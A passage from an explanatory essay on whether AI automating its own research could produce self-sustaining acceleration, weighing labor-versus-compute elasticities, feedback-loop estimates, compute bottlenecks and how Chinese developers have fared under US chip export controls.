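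If Davidson is right that only labor sped up, the evidence rules out more elasticities the larger the acceleration was. With the equal contributions in Cotra's example, METR's central estimate means that algorithms improve three times as fast. An elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights can't explain this, because it caps research effort at double. At METR's low figure of 1.3, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which four times the labor would achieve even with an elasticity of 0.5. So an elasticity of zero looks wrong in either case, while 0.5 is hard to defend only if METR's central estimate is about right.

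Davidson himself expects any compute bottleneck to appear later. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in labor and almost none from the next. A company could therefore see a large acceleration for a year or two and then find that more AI labor hardly helps. Davidson estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the pace didn't keep rising.

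### When progress would feed itself

A faster pace isn't necessarily an accelerating one. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labor or compute. They break the process into a loop of three steps:

1. A more capable model increases the company's research effort.
2. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms. In the past, research inputs and algorithmic efficiency each grew about threefold a year, so 15% more effort eventually made algorithms about 15% more efficient.
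3. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. A 15% gain in efficiency adds about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

One point of capability is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%, because a 15% increase is enough to produce the next point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. AI gave researchers little measurable help at that time. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to a further gain of a little over half a point, then about a third of a point, and so on, until the total reaches about 2.3 points. AI would speed up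 its own development, but the gains would shrink with each round.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also measures labor rather than total research effort. With Greenblatt's exponents, four times the labor produces only 2.1 times the effort, which lowers the estimate to about 5% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts the improvement in algorithms at tenfold a year, counting everything that happens after pre-training. If research inputs still tripled each year, each unit of effort achieved about twice as much as they assumed, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. Then 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but 5% wouldn't. They also think the true figure has been rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1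 to GPT-2 did. Their paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment, which makes the higher figures more plausible.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration can stop. Suppose a company's chips run at half their possible efficiency. AI systems may be very good at rewriting the programs to fix this, because they can quickly measure whether each change helped, but they can at most double the efficiency. A new kind of network is harder to evaluate, so AI may help less with designing one. Progress would be fast while AI worked through the easily measured problems, then slow down when only the others were left. Training compute could also become the limit if the best new algorithms show their advantage only in larger training runs than the company can run. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because they expected to keep getting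 more compute. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that don't need larger runs.

AI labor also uses chips, and a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with a fixed supply of chips can't expand its AI workforce tenfold without taking chips from other work, unless the AI needs less compute to run. Better algorithms do reduce the compute it needs, so the examples with fixed compute are still realistic.

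In another loop, better models bring in more revenue, which the company uses to buy more chips. This loop may well be the stronger one at present, but it works by adding hardware.

Companies could measure the elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to reveal much. As the table shows, twice the labor yields 1.3 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.5 times at an elasticity of 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. The difference would be far easier to detect in a trial that gave some teams ten times as much AI labor, which would yield 1.8 times the effort at the lower elasticity and 4.3 times at the higher.

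### Chinese developers under chip controls

US export controls are close to a national-scale experiment. Since 2022, they have restricted Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips without reducing the number of researchers those companies can employ. If computing power were what limited progress, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind.

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon, unlike Moonshot, faces no export controls on its supply of chips. Ideas, or at least engineering skill, evidently make up for a good deal of missing compute.

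The real lag is probably longer than three months, because leading American companies have stronger unreleased models and general test scores can miss weaknesses. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap twice as large in cybersecurity.

A short lag also doesn't show that Chinese companies could make the same progress alone. Epoch AI lists three ways a company with little compute can keep up: improving its own algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copying their published or leaked innovations, or training on the outputs of their models. Only the first gives it a real chance of taking the lead. The other two depend on somebody else having already used the compute. Even the first closes the gap only if the improvements help the company more than they help its rivals. When DeepSeek publishes a method that saves compute, American companies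 can use it on their larger supply of chips.

People disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation from American models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Both sides have a motive, the official to emphasize distillation and the companies to play it down. If the official is right, the three-month lag mostly measures how quickly a company can copy, and is poor evidence that it can discover new methods with few chips.

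Chinese companies have also gotten around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December that computers with Nvidia chips were probably being smuggled too. Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they had, so we can't calculate how much progress they made per unit of compute.

A new US rule may provide a better test. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced chips in foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot would still have the same researchers and could read the same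 papers, so it apparently doesn't believe ideas alone can maintain its pace.

The forecast is consistent with compute being important but partly replaceable. In Greenblatt's formula, research effort halves if compute falls to about a fifth and labor stays the same. Moonshot could lose that much compute if it rents well over half of its chips abroad, but the share isn't public. The delay might also have little to do with research. A company with a fifth of the chips needs five times as long for the same training run, even if it already knows what to train.
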